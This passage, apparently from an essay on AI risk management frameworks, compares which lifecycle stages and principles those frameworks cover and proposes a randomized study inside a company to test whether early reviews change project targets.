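Nine of the 16 frameworks in the inventory by Xia and colleagues nominally covered planning, including six that nominally covered every stage of a system's life. Pennsylvania's assessment tool covered only planning, requirements and design, where most framing happens, but Xia and colleagues recorded no guidance in it on reducing identified risks. Their figures may slightly understate coverage, because they counted Microsoft's impact assessment template among the seven documents that named no stages, although Microsoft's standard had teams complete it early.

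In the same inventory, six of the 16 frameworks didn't specify the stakeholders, meaning who carries out the assessment or whose work it examines. Only five included contestability, the ability of affected people to challenge a system's decisions, among their principles.

According to a 2025 study by Kuehnert and colleagues that the Knight essay cites, most AI risk management tools support designers and developers while they work with data and build statistical models. By then a team has usually chosen a task, and often a target.

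Evidence about what a framework covers doesn't show whether it changes what teams do. Xia and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how well the frameworks assessed and reduced risks, and the cases described so far are mixed. The telemedicine start-up's chief executive overrode an early review, while Amsterdam and Microsoft abandoned systems only after deploying them. None of these cases compares similar projects with and without a framework, so they can't show how much difference the framework made.

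A company with many AI projects could make that comparison itself. It could randomly choose half of its new projects for an early review, and have every team record its target at the first meeting and again at launch. It could then count how many teams in each half changed their target or gave up the project. Outside experts who don't know which teams had a review would also need to judge the changes, because a new target can be worse than the old one, as CarCorp's was.
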